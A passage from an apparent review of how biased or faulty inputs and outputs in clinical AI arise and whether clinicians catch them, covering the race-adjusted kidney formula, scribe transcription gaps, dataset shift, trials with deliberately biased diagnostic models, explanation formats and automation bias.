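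The multiplier made Black patients look healthier, which could delay a transplant. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney before they need dialysis, once their estimate falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 without the race term, a Black patient's result was 18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9, just too high to qualify. The unadjusted estimate would have to fall to about 17.3 for the patient to qualify. If it was falling by two points a year, the race term would delay the start of waiting time by about 16 months.

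Medical students and doctors led the campaign against the race term, arguing that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass or anything else that affects creatinine. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the term in 2017 after students there objected, and campaigns in San Francisco and Seattle also succeeded. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race in September 2021, 22 years after the term came into use.

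The campaigners could question the formula without a new dataset, but researchers needed one to replace it. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, tested the options on people whose kidney function had been measured directly. The 2009 formula overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Without its race term, it would have underestimated their kidney function by 7.1. The new formula underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9, so its errors still differ between the groups, though they no longer delay Black patients' transplants. Underestimates can also do harm, since they may lead doctors to reduce a drug dose or turn down a potential kidney donor.

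The correction also helped patients whom the old formula had already disadvantaged. The national transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it required them to identify Black patients on the waiting list who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to backdate their waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the list.

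### Speech that software transcribes worse

An ambient scribe transcribes the recorded consultation before it drafts the note, so a transcription error becomes a faulty input to the draft. The usual measure of these errors is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on matched clips of Black and White speakers, 2,141 from each group. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. More than 20% of the clips from Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from White speakers. The fault was in the part of the software that recognises sounds, and errors became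 more common as speakers used more features of African American English.

The figures come from recorded interviews rather than consultations, and speech recognition has changed a lot since 2020, so they don't measure the error rates of today's scribes. Wolfe and Welsh, who searched the literature up to March 2026, still consider the disparity a reason to audit scribes for bias.

Of the faulty inputs described here, a transcription error should be the easiest to catch in a single case, because the doctor heard what the patient said and can compare it with the draft. Patients who read their own records can do the same. But a fluent draft may hide a garbled transcript. If the software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the note still reads normally, and a doctor who checks it hours later may not remember the patient's answer.

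Like other group-level disparities, the gap in accuracy between groups of speakers is much harder to notice. Dictation software had been on sale since the 1990s, but researchers needed matched recordings to measure the gap. The West Midlands staff who suspected a similar problem with regional accents had no such comparison. If a hospital kept clinicians' edits to scribe notes, it could use them to make one.

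Selective use could hide the problem further. In one emergency department that Wolfe and Welsh describe, doctors used the scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible visits. Across the emergency studies in their review, doctors tended to use scribes for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter. If doctors turn the scribe off because they expect it to perform badly, they protect those patients but leave no record of the errors it would have made.

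### Dataset shift and its warning signs

A model can also become faulty without any change to its software. In dataset shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice makes the model's current inputs differ from its training data. This causes bias when it affects one group more than another, for example when a city hospital takes over rural clinics and uses its model on their patients.

In the same spring that Sjoding noticed the oximeter problem, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the hospital's patients and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model began to produce spurious alerts, and the hospital's AI committee switched it off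 in April 2020, within weeks of the outbreak's arrival.

Finlayson and colleagues use this case to show why clinicians should take note when a model's predictions clash with their own judgement. Their letter and its supplement also list more specific changes that clinicians can report, including the examples below.

| What changed | Example of a model affected | What clinicians can report |
|---|---|---|
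| Equipment or tests | A hip-fracture model relied on which scanner took the X-ray | A new scanner or a new way of taking measurements |
| Record software | A model predicting deaths in intensive care became less accurate after a change of software | Scores that shift for some patients after an update |
| Patients or setting | A rheumatoid arthritis model's AUC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one | Patients unlike those the service usually treats |
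| How common a disease is | A pneumonia model did poorly at hospitals with different rates of the disease | Risks that are consistently too high or too low for one group |
| Habits of practice | Ink marks on the skin changed how often a melanoma model raised false alarms | New routines for ordering tests, marking skin or coding diagnoses |

Clinicians can recognise most of these signs without detecting a statistical disparity. A radiographer knows that the department has a new scanner, and a nurse knows that the ward has started admitting patients from another region. They can report the change before anyone has found an error, and the data team can then check whether the model still works for each group. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell the person who sent a report what happened next.

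The false sepsis alarms at Michigan were unusually easy to act on because they interrupted staff and increased suddenly. Missed cases are harder to notice. When no alert appears, staff have nothing to disagree with, and they may treat the patient's sepsis without learning that the model missed it. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that a separate Michigan analysis of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

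### Why some flaws lasted for decades

The histories of the oximeter and the kidney formula cast doubt on whether clinicians will catch faulty inputs. Intensive care doctors had compared oximeters with blood tests for decades, and kidney specialists had seen the race term on many reports. If they let these flaws stand, they may also miss subtler ones in AI.

A common reply is that nobody had asked clinicians to look. The Michigan team confirmed the oximeter problem within months of taking an interest, using measurements the hospital already had. If hospitals had asked intensive care staff to report mismatches along with the patient's skin tone, Allada's suspicion in Oregon and Hamed's in Michigan could have added to the same count.

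But the reply does not explain why people who did look had so little effect. A 2005 paper in an anaesthesia journal had reported that skin pigmentation made oximeters inaccurate, but Sjoding says "these findings weren't considered significant enough to change practice". Moran-Thomas found that doctors and device designers tended to deny that the error mattered in practice. The race term in the formula was never hidden. In both cases, the longest delay came after the flaw was known, when no one with the power to change the device or the formula thought it serious enough to act on.

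Asking clinicians to look for faulty inputs would also help some of them more than others. An intensive care doctor could have compared two measurements of the same patient's oxygen. Most of the emergency doctors in Alsan and colleagues' study had only the oximeter, so they would have needed someone else's data to know that a reading of 94% meant something different for their Black patients.

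## Experiments in which clinicians used biased models

The veterans' emergency doctors might have corrected for the oximeter's error if they had known about it, but researchers can't tell from hospital records what a doctor knew or noticed. They can study this more directly by building a model with a known bias, giving it to clinicians and comparing their decisions with and without it. These experiments test two steps of the check together: whether clinicians recognise a faulty output and whether they resist it.

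### A trial with three planted biases

Sarah Jabbour, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published a large randomised trial of this kind in 2023. Michael Sjoding, who had led the oximeter study, was a senior author. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the trial's online survey.

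The survey had nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure. They assessed the first two patients without help, as a baseline. According to The Hospitalist, the next six vignettes came with a model's estimates for the three diseases, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A standard model produced the estimates for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model produced the other three.

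ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists three models with planted biases, and each participant saw one of them. The first model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each model gave standard estimates for the other two diseases. None of the three biases would look absurd in a single case. Many 85-year-olds in respiratory failure, for example, do have pneumonia.

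About half the clinicians also saw an explanation with each estimate. It was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's output. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. For the standard model, the colour lies over the diseased lung. For the pneumonia bias, the team trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The colour therefore lies over the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where bone density indicates age.

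Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of their judgements right.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but even the upper bound is well short of the full loss.

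The average also understates how far the clinicians followed the biased estimates, because the planted bias affected only one of the three judgements they made per patient. If the other two stayed at their usual accuracy, accuracy on the third fell by about 34 points (3 × 11.3). Most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out a disease the patient does not have. Clinicians were accepting diagnoses that the rest of the vignette did not support.

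Participants could reject a false pneumonia diagnosis using the evidence in the case itself, without comparing old patients with young ones. Three biased vignettes were too few for anyone to work out the pattern, and many participants may not have thought to look for one. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know AI models could be systematically biased. However, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which cannot distinguish clinicians who noticed nothing from those who had doubts but followed the model anyway.

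### Why a heatmap can fail to reveal bias

The result surprised the researchers. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected participants to stop relying on the model, because they had made it obvious in the explanations that the model was "completely focused" on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but the clinician has to work out why. To catch the pneumonia bias, a clinician had to see that the colour was on bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was estimating age instead of detecting infection. Someone who did not know that models take such shortcuts could easily see the colour on bone and assume that the software had found something subtle. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan account that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation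 is communicating".

Some biases do not come from any one part of an image. A filter changes the whole X-ray, so highlighting a patch could not show that the filter caused the COPD estimates. The same is probably true of race, since Gichoya and colleagues found that covering parts of an image barely affected a model's ability to predict the patient's race.

A heatmap can also look right when the model is biased. Suppose a model examines the lungs of every patient but needs stronger signs of pneumonia before it flags a woman. Its heatmaps would highlight the lungs in both sexes, which would reassure a radiologist who checked them. The Michigan trial was a favourable test of heatmaps because its biased models relied on the wrong part of the image.

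Heatmaps have not helped much with ordinary errors either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers explanations of all kinds. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that they made it worse.

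### Written explanations from LLMs

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might explain a model better than a picture. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would expose the planted bias at once. But the model would have to produce that sentence, and written explanations usually give medical reasons instead.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, and about 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. They believed they were using four different AI models, but the same model made every suggestion.

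When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text was most misleading when the AI named the wrong disease but described the image fairly accurately. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. They still preferred text, and rated the supposed heatmap model as 17% less accurate than the supposed text model.

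A biased model can also support a wrong conclusion with true statements. An LLM that recommends mental health assessments too readily for homeless patients can justify each one by citing stress or poor sleep that the patient does have. *Beyond Accuracy* warns that a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. The patient's homelessness could therefore change the recommendation without appearing in the stated reasons.

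*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

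Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the LLM's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the LLM's answer 80.0% of the time with the list, 30.4% with the reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. These rates are rough, because the reasoning version was wrong in only four of the 20 cases.

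Part of the 12.2-point gain may also have come from more accurate advice. The LLM was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of the reasoning format was no longer significant. However, this restriction removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered, and the reasoning format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the LLM's correctness.

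In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital first saw an LLM's ten suggested diagnoses and then its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved overall. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, though, doctors often did no better than before, or did worse, even after they had read the reasoning. (The paper calls such lists "biased", meaning wrong rather than unfair to a group.)

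The clearest evidence that clinicians can resist a persuasive but wrong explanation comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people trusted the LLM's explanations whether they were right or wrong and found vague ones more convincing, but incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the physicians. The physicians could compare the explanation with a photograph of the rash, which may be easier than judging a claim about faint shadows on an X-ray. But the model was designed to be fair across skin tones, so the errors they resisted were ordinary ones, and they had no group bias to detect.

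### Advice worded as an instruction or a description

The Michigan trial tested errors in single cases, whereas Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, deliberately introduced a disparity between groups. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as White or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

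One group decided without AI. The rest received advice from an LLM, either an unbiased version or one that suggested calling the police much more often for African American and Muslim men. The researchers worded the advice either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a descriptive flag that the call carried a risk of violence. In the descriptive version, no flag appeared when the model selected medical help.

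The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a value above 1 means that clinicians were more likely to call the police. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30 in 100 White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40 in 100 African American men in the same situation.

| Advice the clinicians received | African American men, compared with White men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | When the model suggested police or flagged violence, compared with when it did not |
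|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Unbiased, as an instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased, as an instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased, as a description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased, as a description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians who decided alone showed no significant racial or religious bias, but those who received biased instructions did. Clinicians followed the biased model's instructions about as closely as the unbiased model's. Non-experts reacted in much the same way, so professional experience gave little protection against the bias. Each clinician saw only eight calls, far too few to reveal the disparity.

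The descriptive wording seems to have protected patients, though the evidence is firmer for following the advice (the last column) than for the comparison by race. Under biased descriptions, the odds ratio for African American men was 1.12, but its confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.65 includes the 1.54 found under biased instructions. The intervals for following the advice, 1.81 to 4.4 under biased instructions and 0.57 to 1.33 under biased descriptions, do not overlap.

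It isn't clear that clinicians recognised the bias when they saw descriptions. They also followed the unbiased model less closely when it only flagged a risk, so the wording may mostly have weakened the advice, whether or not it was biased. Adam and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged violence so often. They caution that stating race and religion openly in the text may have put participants on their guard. A name, voice or photograph might have brought out prejudices that the baseline group did not show.

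### Fair advice and unequal results

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still widen the gap between them. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to physicians in 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. The physicians named up to three possible diseases, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answers. The basic version of the AI was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones.

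Without AI, dermatologists included the correct disease among their three answers for 38% of the images, and primary care physicians did so for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. On the eight diseases that made up most of the images, the basic AI raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians. But it widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

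The AI was no worse on dark skin, so the difference must have come from how the primary care physicians used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues think the suggestions prompted these doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that the doctors knew less about what to rule out in dark skin. Lyme disease, for instance, typically causes a bull's-eye rash that is red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Primary care physicians who saw mostly White patients were already seven points less accurate on dark skin before they used the AI.

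This kind of bias counts against relying on users to catch problems. The AI itself was fair, so an audit of the software would find no bias and the physicians would have no fault in it to report. Only someone who compared the physicians' final diagnoses by skin tone would see the problem.

In the later experiment by Xu and colleagues, assistance from a fair model raised accuracy and reduced the disparities between skin tones, so AI assistance does not always widen them. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and Groh was one of its authors. Details of the interface may explain some of the difference between these results. In the 2024 experiment, reversing the order of three buttons made participants nine points less likely to adopt the AI's suggestion as their leading diagnosis.

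Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found that physicians' accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points after advice from GPT-4, whether the patient was a White man or a Black woman. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing one of these patients, who had chest pain and spoke the same script in both versions. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

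For the first two questions, the physicians read the same prepared advice whichever patient they had seen. For the other two, they could question the LLM themselves. The trial therefore did not test whether they would detect a bias, and with one vignette and 25 physicians per patient, it could have missed a moderate difference in how they used the advice. It does show that physicians will readily change their minds after reading an LLM's answer. Scores rose about equally for both patients, so the gap between them barely changed, from 16 points before the advice to 15 afterwards. The initial gap favoured the Black woman, and the trial did not reproduce the bias that an earlier study with the same videos had found in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

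### How far vignettes resemble practice

The biases planted in experiments are cruder than most real ones. The Michigan pneumonia model gave every patient over 80 a high estimate, whereas real systems tend to treat a group differently in only some cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of five commercial LLMs in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Some of those changes are presumably noise that any rewording would produce. Another audit it cites compared LLMs' triage decisions with patients' later outcomes and found harmful changes in priority linked to homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use and age, but not to race, language or insurance.

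A subtler bias than the crude one tested would cause fewer wrong decisions, so the 11.3-point loss is a poor estimate of the average harm from a real model. But a subtler bias would also be harder to notice. If clinicians accept a false diagnosis of pneumonia that their own evidence contradicts, they are unlikely to notice that a model makes a recommendation slightly more often for one group.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) tested a bias closer to those that developers create by accident. It came from class imbalance, meaning the training data contained many more examples of one outcome than of another. The imbalance made participants worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Combined with their own tendency to neglect how common a condition is, it also influenced their decisions before they saw the AI's advice. If the same happens to clinicians who use a biased model every day, it would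 weaken the independent judgement they need to recognise the model's errors.

Vignette studies probably underestimate clinicians in other ways. A doctor who doubts an estimate on the ward can listen to the patient's chest again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see whether antibiotics work. Participants in the Michigan survey couldn't do any of this. They also had no time to learn how a model tends to behave, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong. But the survey was easier than ward work in some ways, because nobody called them away to other patients and the relevant facts were gathered on one screen.

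Some researchers have run more realistic tests. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), intensive care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They reviewed each patient's records and examined a mannequin. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. The AI's recommendations were safe for some patients and unsafe for others. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) also used a physical simulation, in which 38 intensive care physicians each spent about an hour.

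A simulation like this could include a biased model, but 38 doctors treating six patients each would make only 228 decisions, too few to detect a moderate difference between two groups of patients. The Michigan team was able to collect several times as many judgements on its biased models alone because participants could complete the survey online.

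## Why clinicians accept wrong outputs, and what reduces it

Some clinicians in the Michigan trial accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia that the rest of the case contradicted. They may have stopped looking once they saw the model's estimate, or noticed the conflict and trusted the model anyway. Either would be automation bias, because they had evidence against the output. Accepting a wrong output without such evidence is a different problem, which more vigilance will not solve.

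*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. Clinicians make a commission error when they adopt a wrong output, and an omission error when they overlook something because the system did not flag it.

### Other reasons for accepting a wrong output

Clinicians sometimes agree with a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In their study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's preferred diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong answer 55.8%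 of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Lack of knowledge, or a misleading case, therefore explains most of the agreement. The other 17 percentage points may be automation bias, though the difference was not statistically significant. One author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Clinicians can also be right to trust an output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Radiologists who dismissed every suggestion would presumably lose much of that benefit. Trust is well placed when clinicians accept correct outputs far more often than incorrect ones, which they don't always do. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026) describes an experiment in which 19 surgeons accepted 76.9% of an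 AI's correct suggestions about where to cut and 60.6% of its incorrect ones.

Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by an answer seen early on, whether it comes from software, a colleague or a referral letter. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Rosbach and colleagues would score this as 0.5, because the pathologist moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist, but it is automation bias if the pathologist had good reasons for the first estimate and disregarded them.

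Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers credited it to an AI or to a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human had written them. Labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not make doctors much more careful.

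### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

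| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns refer to different mammograms, so the gap between them is not a fall in accuracy, though people often describe it that way. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if inexperienced readers would have got 60% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

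Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. A radiologist who sees that many errors has good reason to become suspicious, so users of a more reliable product might defer to it even more.

In a smaller experiment, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be the same size in routine screening.

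Omission errors of this kind matter for bias because a model can miss more disease in one group than in others, as some earlier chest X-ray models did in Black and female patients. If clinicians look less closely where the model has marked nothing, they will also miss more disease in that group, and they will have no disagreement with the model to report.

### What makes people defer

Users learn to accept the outputs of a system that is usually right. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish credibility, and a hospital product may have been giving correct suggestions for months.

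*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor checking an LLM's diagnosis has to redo most of the diagnostic reasoning. A group-level disparity is even harder to verify.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The percentage matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that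 a mutation is absent.

Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nobody made the second estimate without AI, so some of these experts might have changed their minds anyway.

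Such reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, with 19 in each condition. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4, but these averages rest on only 38 cases. The evidence is firmer across all the images, where the countdown raised the experts' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on the scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is an imperfect substitute for a long list of waiting cases.

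Time pressure could create a disparity even if the software works equally well for all patients. Doctors are often rushed in consultations through an interpreter. If they rely more on the software when rushed, they will correct fewer of its mistakes for patients who need an interpreter.

Less experienced clinicians tend to defer more to AI. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, from under five years to over 15. The mammography results show a similar pattern, although only five radiologists were in the most experienced group. Experience probably helps less with group-level disparities, because even a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms may never have seen the department's error rates compared between groups.

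A clinician's confidence in a decision does not reliably show whether it needs checking. The pathology experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

Doctors may also have legal reasons to agree with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with AI. But Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows an incorrect recommendation may also be liable.

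### Why vigilance pays less as models improve

Even a doctor with plenty of time can introduce some errors while correcting others. Suppose a doctor checks 1,000 of a system's recommendations, corrects half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overrides 5% of the right ones. The table compares the results for an older model that is wrong 20% of the time and a newer one that is wrong 2% of the time.

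| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones the doctor corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Right ones the doctor overrides | 40 | 49 |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 71% | 17% |
| Errors left after checking | 140 | 59 |

Checking the older model's outputs reduces errors from 200 to 140, but checking the newer model's outputs raises them from 20 to 59. Patients would therefore do better on average if the doctor accepted all of the newer model's outputs. Checking adds more errors than it removes once the model's error rate falls below about 9%. It also takes more time per corrected error as the model improves. At two minutes per check, the doctor spends 20 minutes per corrected error with the older model and over three hours with the newer one.

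Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a similar argument in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect human correction to worsen care once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human reduced performance on tasks where the AI already performed better. They acknowledge that most evidence on medical AI comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI.

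Their argument concerns average performance, which can hide a bias. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients need an interpreter, and 12 of the newer model's 20 errors affect them. The model is then wrong for 12% of these patients and about 0.9% of the others. Checking the recommendations for patients who need interpreters would correct six errors and introduce about four, a small gain. Checking the recommendations for the other 900 patients would correct four errors and introduce about 45.

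The best policy would be to check only the first group, but the doctor cannot know this until someone compares the two. Meanwhile, about five in six of the doctor's overrides are mistakes, which strongly discourages overriding. It is also optimistic to assume that the doctor recognises half of the wrong recommendations in both groups. If the errors that affect patients with interpreters are harder to recognise, checking could make care worse for them too.

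### Training

A trial in Pakistan shows that accepting wrong AI outputs can remain a large problem even after clinicians are taught about AI errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

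Physicians who received error-free LLM recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the overall gap. Using the LLM was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

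The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points is the help that physicians lost when the researchers replaced good advice with bad.

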